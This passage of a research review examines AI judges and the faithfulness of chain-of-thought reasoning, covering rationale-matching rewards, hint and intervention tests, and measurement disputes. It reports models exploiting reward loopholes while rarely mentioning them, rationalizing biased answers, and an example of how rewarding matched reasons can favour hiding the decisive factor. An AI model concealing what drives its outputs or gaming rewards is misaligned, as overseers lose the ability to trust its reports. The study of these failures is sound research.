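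But the panel's score on any one criterion agreed almost as well with the experts' ratings on the other three (0.85) as with their ratings on that one, so the judges were mostly measuring overall quality. If such a judge gives a summary a low score for fluency and criticizes its wording, the score may reflect a low assessment of the summary as a whole. The experts' ratings on different criteria must also have been correlated, or one overall impression couldn't have matched them all so closely. People may therefore also score individual criteria partly by their overall impression.

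AI judges also don't always agree closely with humans. *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact* reports 404 evaluations of health messages, in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all gave higher scores than human experts. The gap was especially large for persuasiveness.

### The same task for people and models

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, tried to compare the process as well as the verdicts. They first had six models classify 2,286 English-language news outlets as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages, and compared the results with ratings from NewsGuard, an organization whose experts assess news sites.

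The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected about a third of them. They also rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

Each model had to list words from the homepage that were critical to its classification. When the researchers repeated the test with only the outlet's web address, GPT-4o mini's F1 score barely fell, from 0.79 to 0.77, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell from 0.86 to 0.78. GPT-4o mini could apparently reach most of its verdicts from what it had learned about the outlets in training. The words on the homepage might still have influenced it when they were there, but a model's listing them is weak evidence that they did.

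For the direct comparison, 50 Italian-speaking adults with no training in assessing news followed the same procedure as a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash:

1. Choose five of six criteria and rank them by importance.
2. Read an outlet's homepage and up to two articles.
3. Score the outlet on each chosen criterion from 1 to 5.
4. Decide whether the outlet is reliable.

The researchers could compare people's and agents' judgments of 27 Italian outlets. The agents rated as unreliable 77% of the outlets that people found reliable. Both groups nearly always ranked factual accuracy as their top criterion. The agents tended to put transparency about ownership in their top three, while people rarely chose it and often ranked it last. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

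Loru and colleagues conclude that people probably reached their judgments by understanding the content, while the models relied on word associations and statistical patterns. One of the researchers states the contrast more strongly in an article for Scientific American: "Where a human judges, a model correlates."

The experiment doesn't establish such a sharp contrast. Both groups ranked the criteria before they read any content, so the rankings show what they considered important in principle, which may differ from what influenced their verdicts. The researchers also didn't observe how participants used the articles. They inferred deliberation partly from earlier studies, and they acknowledged that people often rely on surface cues such as tone and fluency.

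The human participants' verdicts did not meaningfully agree with NewsGuard's, and their priorities were further from professional fact-checking than the agents' emphasis on ownership was. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Gemini differs from untrained readers than that it differs from people who deliberate carefully.

### Reasoning inferred from human labels

Developers might make judges more human-like by training them on annotators' actual reasoning, but records of it are scarce. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct this reasoning. They gave a reasoning model the annotators' instructions and an item, such as a short story, and had it write 16 traces that each ended in a rating. They kept the first trace whose rating matched the human one.

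The reconstructed traces helped AI judges agree more closely with human ratings. When Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on them, its average rank correlation with human ratings across eight tests rose from 0.197 to 0.281. Training on the ratings alone gave 0.191. The researchers also used the traces to write clearer rating instructions, which raised the average correlation for four stronger models from 0.316 to 0.361.

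Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify the traces directly, because there are no true human traces to compare them with. They nevertheless conclude that the traces are "high-fidelity proxies for the reasoning paths of human judges". The way they selected the traces doesn't support this. Write x for the item, y for the human rating and t for a trace. Keeping only traces that end in the human rating amounts to sampling from

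$$p(t \mid x, y) \propto p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t)$$

Both terms on the right-hand side describe the model, and the annotator contributes only the label y. If one teacher prefers essay B because its cost figure is correct and another prefers it because she likes trams, they give the same label, so the method would reconstruct the same reasoning for both.

Matching the rating is also a weak test when the model gets 16 attempts. On a five-point scale, a model that picked ratings at random would match the human rating at least once for about 97% of items (1 − (4/5)¹⁶). Many of the human ratings combined those of several annotators, so there was often no single line of human reasoning to recover.

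Another of the researchers' experiments makes the same point. They gave a model the human rating and asked it to explain how someone could have arrived at it. They then removed the rating from each explanation, kept the explanations from which another model could still reach the right rating, and used them to write rating instructions. Here are the resulting correlations with human ratings:

| Source of the instructions | Story engagement | Chatbot correctness | Summary consistency |
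|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.303 | 0.354 | 0.166 |
| Reconstructed traces | 0.380 | 0.370 | 0.188 |
| Explanations written to fit the rating | 0.330 | 0.376 | 0.172 |

Explanations that the model wrote to fit a known rating also improved agreement, and on one task they did slightly better than the reconstructed traces. So a text can help a judge predict human ratings without recording how the raters arrived at them.

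Zhang and colleagues suggest that future annotators could pick the trace that best reflects their own thinking, which would at least add people's own reports of how they decided. But participants in a study by Johansson and colleagues readily explained choices they had never made, so annotators might also accept a well-written trace that doesn't describe how they decided.

### Federal judges and GPT-4o on the same appeal

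*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared models with judges, whose profession is to give reasons. Posner and Saran repeated an experiment in which the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had asked 31 US federal judges to decide a war crimes appeal. The defendant was a military leader convicted of aiding another army's crimes. The experimenters varied whether he seemed sympathetic, for example by showing remorse, and whether an earlier decision supported upholding or reversing the conviction. Spamann and Klöhn had also given the case to 91 law students.

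Posner and Saran had GPT-4o decide each of the four versions 25 times. It differed most from the federal judges when the precedent supported conviction. The judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction every time, but upheld the sympathetic defendant's only about 40% of the time. GPT-4o upheld the two convictions 96% and 100% of the time. It followed precedent much as the students did, and the defendant's character had no significant effect on its verdicts. The judges' percentages are rough because there were only 31 judges across the four versions, but the effect of sympathy on their decisions was statistically significant.

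All three groups also explained their decisions in a short paragraph. This is how often they mentioned different kinds of reasons:

| | Precedent | Statute | Policy | Sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 61% | 34% | 16% | 0% |
| Law students | 63% | 46% | 63% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 76% | 0% | 0% |

Sympathy influenced the federal judges' verdicts, but none of the judges mentioned it, so as a group their rationales didn't faithfully describe what decided the case. GPT-4o didn't mention sympathy either, but sympathy may not have affected its decisions. If so, its reasons were more faithful than the judges' on this factor.

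When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to evaluate the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, sympathy did affect its answers. They report that it agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, whereas the federal judges tended to do the opposite. Its rationales still didn't mention sympathy.

GPT-4o could also imitate a style of deliberation without changing its decision. Posner and Saran told it to apply each of five judicial philosophies to the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction, and it upheld the conviction each time. One of the five was legal realism, which allows judges to depart from formal rules for moral or practical reasons. As a realist, GPT-4o wrote about the realities of modern warfare and the need for accountability, but its verdict was the same.

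The newer reasoning models that Posner and Saran tested mostly didn't behave more like real judges, though the researchers had expected that they might. On average, the models they classify as reasoning models upheld convictions at rates 25 to 60 percentage points away from the federal judges' rates, compared with 7 to 25 for the others. The models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so reasoning may not have caused the larger gap, but there is no sign here that more reasoning made verdicts more human.

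Some of the newer models did respond to sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o failed to respond to it because they had to shorten some of its materials. That seems unlikely, since they shortened only the precedent and the trial judgment. The details about the defendant's character were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

It isn't clear that imitating the federal judges would be an improvement. Some lawyers think judges should depart from precedent when it leads to a bad result, while others consider the influence of sympathy an error. Either way, a model that imitated these judges perfectly would be more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant and explain its decision by citing the law. Posner and Saran recognize that such AI judges would "not explain how they actually decide the cases". Resembling human deliberation therefore can't establish that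 a judge model's reasons are faithful, because people's reasons often aren't. Training on published court opinions probably wouldn't solve the problem, since judges leave sympathy out of those too.

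## Do judges reach the right verdict for the reasons people give?

People's stated reasons may leave out part of what led to their choice, but they usually point to something real in the answers. Researchers can therefore check whether a judge that picked the same answer as the annotators also noticed the faults the annotators wrote about. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (February 2026), Wang and colleagues measured this as rationale consistency, the share of the annotators' reasons that the judge also gives. Even the best judges they tested gave only about 40% of those reasons.

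### Measuring rationale consistency

The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators compare two answers to a request and explain their choice. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 split these explanations into single reasons. It kept specific points about faults in an answer, merged duplicates, and dropped vague remarks and points on which the annotators contradicted each other. The finished set has 1,000 comparisons, 250 each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual requests. Each comparison has three to seven reasons, 4.4 on average.

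The judge lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another model, Qwen3 Plus, compares this list with the human list. It scores a pair of reasons 1 if the judge identified the same fault as the human, with the same key evidence, and 0 if the judge missed the fault, contradicted it or mentioned it only in general terms. Partial matches score in between. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a broad remark such as "A ignores the instructions" cannot count several times.

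Write $s_{ij}$ for the score between human reason i and the judge's reason j, and π for a pairing that uses each reason at most once. The best pairing for a comparison scores

$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij}$$

Dividing S by n, the number of human reasons in that comparison, gives the share that the judge matched. Rationale consistency is the average share over N comparisons:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{S_1}{n_1} + \frac{S_2}{n_2} + \dots + \frac{S_N}{n_N}\right)$$

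This score measures recall, so irrelevant reasons don't lower it. To keep judges from listing every reason they can think of, the researchers made all models give the same number of reasons, such as five.

The human list contains almost no praise, because GPT-5 kept only faults. It can also combine points from several annotators, so perhaps no single person had all of those reasons.

### Two judges, one set of advertisements

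In one comparison, a user wants advertisements for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and a limit of 100. The annotators preferred answer B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. This is how the two judges' reasons compared with the annotators':

| Annotators' reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Matched | Missed |
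| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the format | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Matched | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Matched | Missed |
| **Rationale consistency** | **3/4 = 0.75** | **0/4 = 0** |

o3-mini wrote that B labels its ads "Under 100 Characters", uses attractive emoji and separates its versions clearly. It accepted the label as evidence that B had kept to the limit, and didn't mention that A had broken it. (A's first ad is 119 characters long.)

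The last reason in the table is a fault in the winning answer, so it can't be why anyone preferred B. o3 still gets credit for noticing it. Rationale consistency therefore measures how many of the annotators' points a judge noticed, including points against its own verdict, without distinguishing the ones that decided the verdict.

### Results for 19 models

Across 19 models, those with more accurate verdicts generally had higher rationale consistency, but there were large exceptions. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, yet its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but gave far fewer of the annotators' reasons. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the top models.

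Two checks suggest that the measurement is stable. Scores barely changed when DeepSeek-R1 compared the lists instead of Qwen3 Plus (R² = 0.983), although the two models could agree on which reasons match and still disagree with people. The judges also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing comparisons from other annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved up to first place.

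It's hard to say how bad a score of 0.4 is, because Wang and colleagues report no human score, and one annotator might well miss many of the points that others raised. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is more informative, because both were scored against the same lists with the same strict matching.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap by a different method, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure how similar judges' critiques were to human ones. Among correct verdicts, the critique differed too much from the human one in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. When models solved mathematics problems, a correct answer almost never came with invalid reasoning. The researchers attribute the difference to guessing, since a judge choosing between two answers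 can be right half the time by chance, while a guess at a numerical answer is almost always wrong.

They call the failed critiques flawed, but the test shows only that those critiques differ from what the annotators wrote. Some may make a sound point that the annotators didn't raise.

### Rewarding matched reasons

Outcome rewards seem to make judges' reasons worse. When Wang and colleagues trained a judge this way, its rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. They take this as a sign that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. That's plausible, but a judge could also compare two answers carefully and then write only about the better one.

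Their remedy is to multiply the outcome reward, which is 1 or 0, by a score for the reasons. The score is average precision:

$$AP = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k} P@k \cdot I(k)$$

Here n is again the number of human reasons. I(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 if it doesn't, and P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match. Suppose the annotators gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match. P@1 is 1 and P@3 is 2/3, so the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. The order matters:

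| Ranks of the matching reasons | Average precision | Reward if the verdict is right | Reward if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1 + 1) / 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | (1 + 2/3) / 4 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 | 0.16 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge found two of the four human reasons in each of the first three rows, but it scores higher when it puts them first. The scoring is harsh in the last row, where a correct verdict with reasons that aren't on the list gets no higher score than a wrong verdict, even if those reasons are good.

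Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, once with each reward:

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Rationale consistency rose from 25.1% to 37.2% after training, and one-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons. In one case, a user asked how to stop a Python conversion tool from adding certain imports. The judge trained only on verdicts endorsed a wrong command and matched none of the four human reasons, while the judge trained on both verdicts and reasons matched three.

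The improvement didn't carry over well to creative-writing comparisons, where rationale consistency rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%, though training on verdicts alone lowered it to 16.8%. The judge may have learned mostly what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention.

The verdicts improved on tests that the HelpSteer3 annotators were not involved in. Looking for specific faults probably helps a judge choose. But the combined reward also gives the judge more to learn from because, unlike a verdict-only reward, it can score traces differently even when they all reach the right verdict.

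Average precision also has a loophole, because extra reasons at the end of the list can never lower the score, and Wang and colleagues didn't fix the list's length during training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, used a similar reward based on recall. They normally counted only as many of the judge's claims as there were reference reasons, and the judge listed 3.3 differences between the answers on average. When they removed this limit, it listed 8.1, and its verdicts became slightly less accurate. When they let one claim match several reference reasons, the judge benefited from broad, vague statements. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also warns that judges tend to exploit recall, and uses an F1 score instead, which counts unmatched reasons against the judge.

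### R-Align and the main reason

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, uses a second model to pass or fail the judge's rationale instead of counting reasons. The second model reads a reference rationale, works out which factors decided the comparison, and checks whether the judge explicitly named them. The judge earns 1 if its verdict is right and its rationale passes, and 0 otherwise.

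They call a right verdict with a failing rationale "spurious correctness". In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy, while the other explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it uses bullet points.

For a 14-billion-parameter judge on HelpSteer3, training had these effects:

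| Training | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with a failing rationale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Verdict and rationale | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Verdict-only training again made the rationales worse while slightly improving the verdicts. The effect was less clear for an 8-billion-parameter judge, whose failure rate on HelpSteer3 fell from 45.8% to 44.6%.

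Strong models did much better on this test than on rationale consistency. When GPT-5 with thinking reached the right verdict, its rationale failed only 11.7% of the time. GPT-5 was also near the top in Wang and colleagues' comparison, where the best score on data from the same source was about 0.4. The best judges therefore seem to find the main reason in most cases but miss more than half of the separate points annotators raised.

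Lai and colleagues also tested whether rationales matter when a judge is used to train another model. Qwen3-14B and a specialized judge, RRM-32B, were about equally accurate on HelpSteer3, but 59.0% of RRM-32B's right verdicts had failing rationales, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. A chat model trained with Qwen3-14B as its judge kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its rewards rose. Across a handful of judges, the quality of the resulting chat models had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of cases where the judge gave both a right verdict and a passing rationale, but only 0.37 with the share where the verdict was right, whatever the rationale. The difference is large, but there were too few judges to measure the relationship precisely.

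R-Align's weak point is its reference rationales. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro combined the annotators' comments into one text. The other datasets had no comments, so Gemini was given the correct label and wrote an explanation of why it was right. If it found no important difference, it was instructed to explain how minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting justified the label. Some of these references may therefore be justifications that Gemini invented to fit the label.

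Gemini 3 Pro also checked the rationales in the benchmark, and its own failed least often, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3. Its decisions agreed well with those of human checkers across 53 cases (an F1 score of 0.90). This is evidence that it can compare two rationales, but not that the references it wrote are good.

Lai and colleagues accept that several valid arguments can support one verdict, so strict matching could penalize a good one. They consider this a minor problem because strong models mostly arrive at the reference reasons. But strong models could agree with Gemini because they learned similar habits from similar data.

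### Decision certificates

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, reject the idea that a good rationale must resemble a reference. Their method, from October 2026, treats the rationale as a "decision certificate", an argument that should be strong enough to support the verdict. It scores three things from 0 to 1:

- **Soundness:** are the claims true of the answers, and do the conclusions follow from them?
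- **Coverage:** does the rationale address the issues that matter most in this comparison?
- **Decision support:** do the verified claims justify the verdict?

For decision support, the method assumes that every criterion the rationale leaves open favors the other answer. On code and science questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a rationale establishes that A is better on correctness and instructions, and leaves the rest open. The worst-case margin for A is

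$$B = 0.40 + 0.25 - 0.20 - 0.15 = 0.30$$

and the score is (1 + B) / 2 = 0.65. A rationale that establishes only that A is clearer has a margin of 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70 and a score of 0.15. Praise for an answer's clarity is therefore a weak basis for a verdict, even if the praise is accurate.

The overall quality Q is the geometric mean of the three scores, so a zero on any of them makes the whole certificate worthless. The researchers then combine Q with the outcome O, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

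$$\text{total} = \frac{O + 0.5\,Q}{1.5}$$

A wrong verdict with a perfect rationale gets 0.33 and a right verdict with a worthless rationale gets 0.67, so a right verdict always ranks above a wrong one.

In one case, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² meters. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours. Answer B divides where it should multiply and gets about five minutes. Two sampled judgments chose A. One identified B's error and had a Q of 0.98. The other called "about 5 minutes" factually correct, preferred A for using a more standard value for the speed of light, and had a Q of 0.49. An outcome reward would score the two judgments the same because both chose A. Sun and colleagues used such pairs in DPO training, with the better rationale as the preferred text.

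The three methods differ most in how they treat a right verdict with a poor rationale:

| Method | What a good rationale does | Right verdict, poor rationale | Wrong verdict, good rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gives the annotators' reasons, the important ones first | Little or no reward | No reward |
| R-Align | Names the main reason in the reference | No reward | No reward |
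| Decision certificates | Makes a sound and sufficient case for the verdict | Ranks below a better rationale | Ranks below every right verdict |

With Qwen3-8B, decision certificates raised accuracy on RM-Bench to 76.2%, compared with 73.5% for training on verdicts alone. On JudgeBench, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 48.3% to 52.0%. Sun and colleagues also tested the released 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge, which scored 72.8% on RM-Bench and 48.6% on JudgeBench. That judge had different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about which reward is better.

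The certificates also improved agreement with human reasons, although the training never used those reasons. On Wang and colleagues' benchmark, average precision rose from 0.206 before training to 0.262 after it. It reached 0.221 when the training left out pairs in which both verdicts were right but one rationale was better. Learning to argue soundly apparently leads judges to give more of the reasons people give.

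The method doesn't use reference explanations, but its coverage score compares the rationale with a list of important issues that GPT-4o-mini draws up from the request and the two answers. On 500 examples with human annotations, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the issues in the human reference. A rationale can therefore lose points for omitting an issue that GPT-4o-mini lists but people consider unimportant, or gain nothing for raising an issue that people would find decisive but GPT-4o-mini missed.

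### Why matching reasons can still be unfaithful

Wang and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for judges that reach right verdicts for wrong reasons. The term usually means what it does in the 2019 work they cite by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, where a model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training so that its developers won't change that goal. Nothing in the rationale experiments suggests that a judge has such a goal. o3-mini also gave its weak reasons openly, writing that it liked the emoji.

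If the emoji and the labels led o3-mini to choose B, its rationale was faithful even though its rationale consistency was zero. o3 gave better reasons, but they may not be the ones that decided its verdict. Both are reasoning models, so each could have reached its verdict in its reasoning block before writing the list that the researchers scored.

A falling score is ambiguous for the same reason. After verdict-only training, a judge may mention style more often because it now relies on style more often, which would make its reasons worse by human standards but no less faithful to how it reaches its verdicts.

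Checking that the verdict follows from the rationale doesn't solve the problem either. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 comparisons in seven languages, each with human preferences and reasons. They found that judges can write rationales that support their verdicts well even when people disagree with those verdicts. Training can also produce this consistency directly. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a model was trained on rationales that a teacher model had written knowing the correct label, and its own rationales then fitted its decisions better by about 9 percentage points. As with RM-R1's distilled traces, the model was learning to imitate justifications.

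When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, it learned to list reasons that matched the annotators' but gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Multiplying that reward by the outcome reward fixes the contradiction, because the verdict must also be right, but the judge still doesn't have to base its verdict on its reasons. A judge could choose an essay because it is labeled as a professor's, list the faults that annotators usually mention, and earn the full reward whenever the professor's essay is the better one.

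Sun and colleagues tested whether rationales respond to the evidence. They edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed, then checked whether the rationale changed its assessment of that issue. Their training raised the share of rationales that did from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. The trained judges were also more likely to keep their verdict when the answers swapped places, so their verdicts depended less on position, an influence that a rationale could fail to mention. Despite these improvements, a judge can describe an edited answer accurately and still base its verdict on the label. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that the rationales reflect how the model decides.

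A reward for matching human reasons can even discourage a faithful rationale. Suppose annotators gave four reasons for preferring essay B, and a judge prefers B mainly because of the professor label. If it lists two of the annotators' reasons and says nothing about the label, it earns (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50. The prompt asks for reasons in order of importance, so an honest judge would put the label first and the same two reasons after it. No annotator mentioned the label, so this judge earns only

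$$\frac{1/2 + 2/3}{4} = 0.29$$

If the two lists lead to B equally often, an outcome reward treats them the same. The combined reward favors the list that leaves out the label. This is a small example of how training pressure on written reasoning can teach models to hide what they are doing.

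## What is known about the faithfulness of reasoning in language models?

Most of the evidence on whether written reasoning is faithful comes from models answering multiple-choice questions, not from judge models. These questions have known answers, so researchers can easily tell when a small change to the prompt has led a model to a wrong answer. They mostly use two tests. The hint test adds a hint to the question and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. The intervention test alters the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes.

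### The hint test

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random and add a hint that points to it, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks it is correct.
3. Ask again, and keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
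4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If it does, the test counts the reasoning as faithful, and otherwise as unfaithful.

The hint is a cue, and the last step measures cue acknowledgment. The third step is needed because a model that ignored the hint has nothing to acknowledge.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues made the test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. For one hint, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). Hints like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that had followed a hint, and only one mentioned the hint.

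Those models had no special training in long reasoning. In April 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and an answer that someone had obtained without authorization. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For the hints that matter most for safety, the rates fell to 20% and 29%.

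Claude's chains of thought averaged about 2,060 tokens when they left out the hint and 1,440 when they mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

Chen, Benton and colleagues also tested whether training a model with outcome rewards makes it more open about using hints. The share of cases in which it acknowledged the hint rose at first, then leveled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 20% on the harder GPQA. They also trained models in environments with a loophole that earned reward without solving the task. The models learned to use the loophole in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in less than 2%.

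### The intervention test

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues changed the reasoning instead of the question. They cut a chain of thought short and asked for the answer immediately, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the reasoning, or replaced it with a row of dots. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is missing or wrong, the model probably didn't depend on that reasoning.

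The results varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, a chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three of the eight tasks, including easy science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. Larger models depended less on their reasoning on most tasks, perhaps because they could answer more of the questions directly. The rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so when reasoning did help, its content mattered and not just the extra computation.

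The two tests can give different results for the same text. In the tram example, the professor label could make a judge praise essay A more often without ever mentioning the professor. If the verdict then follows from the praise, the judge will do well on the intervention test and fail the hint test. A model that names the hint in reasoning that doesn't affect its answer will do well on the hint test and fail the intervention test.

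### Answering "yes" to opposite questions

Both tests add something artificial to the prompt or the reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without such additions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of factual questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", each in a separate run. Unless X and Y are equal, exactly one of the answers should be "yes". Models sometimes argued coherently for "yes" to both questions, or for "no" to both.

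A single contradiction could be an accident, since a model can write different reasoning each time it answers the same question, so the researchers looked for systematic contradictions over repeated answers. They found preliminary evidence that some models lean toward "yes" or "no" on certain kinds of question and then write an argument that fits. None of the arguments gives the lean as a reason. The researchers call this pattern implicit post-hoc rationalization.

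| Model | Question pairs with this pattern |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The reasoning models did much better than the small chat models, though none was perfect. The researchers also found that, on hard mathematics problems, models sometimes used subtly illogical steps to make a speculative answer look like a rigorous proof.

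Pairwise judging with the answers swapped is nearly the same experiment:

| Task | First run | Second run | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual comparison | Is X bigger than Y? | Is Y bigger than X? | The same word both times |
| Pairwise judging | A shown first, B second | B shown first, A second | The same position both times |

A judge that prefers whichever essay comes first has to praise essay A in one run and essay B when the order is swapped. Similarly, a model biased toward answering "yes" has to argue that X is bigger than Y, then that Y is bigger than X when the question is reversed. A reader who sees only one run has no reason to be suspicious.

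The low rates in the first table probably don't apply to judging. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the pattern on 0.14% of factual pairs, but in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, its verdicts conflicted after a swap on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones, even though it explained itself first. The gap is very large, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the judging study compared single verdicts and so also counted accidental conflicts. On questions about size or date, the model can recall the answer, which will usually overcome a slight bias, but it has no such fact to recall when two answers are about equally good.

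### Is silence about a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava think the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A chain of thought is a short summary of a vast amount of computation, so it has to leave things out. They argue that reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete even if the model used the steps that are written down.

They first reproduced the usual result. With three small models, three question sets and three kinds of hint, the test labeled at least 80% of the chains of thought unfaithful. They then applied two other tests to the chains labeled unfaithful. The first replaced the whole chain with three dots, as Lanham and colleagues had done with longer rows. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings, and in up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B. The second trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether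 its direct answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Gemma-3-4b did better on the first of these tests and worse on the second, so the two tests also disagree with each other.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each answer 128 times to see whether the model would mention the hint if it had more chances. Suppose n of the samples switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint. The chance that k of them, drawn at random, include at least one mention is

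$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4b with k = 16. The other two models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares, more samples made little difference for any model.

The figure of 0.9 is possible even if the model rarely mentions the hint. If it does so in only 13% of its samples, 16 samples will include at least one mention about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). The result shows that the model can mention the professor, but a user normally reads only one sample, which usually won't include that mention.

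Their most useful finding is that a hint can influence the answer partly through a chain of thought that never mentions it. They found this using causal mediation analysis, which separates an effect that passes through an intermediate step from one that bypasses it. The professor label can act on a judge in the same way, by prompting praise in its reasoning that then helps produce the verdict. Whether leaving out the label makes the reasoning unfaithful or only incomplete, a reader of that reasoning still can't tell whether the label mattered.

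### The same answers, three different rates

A second problem is deciding what counts as mentioning the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models had switched to a hinted answer, and classified each one in three ways. The first method looked for 38 text patterns, such as a phrase about what the professor suggested. The second used the same patterns and passed whatever they missed to a panel of three language models. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

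| Model answering the questions | Text patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| **All 12 models** | **74.4%** | **82.6%** | **69.7%** |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models for faithfulness by the panel method but seventh by Claude's assessment. OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth by the panel method and third by Claude's assessment.

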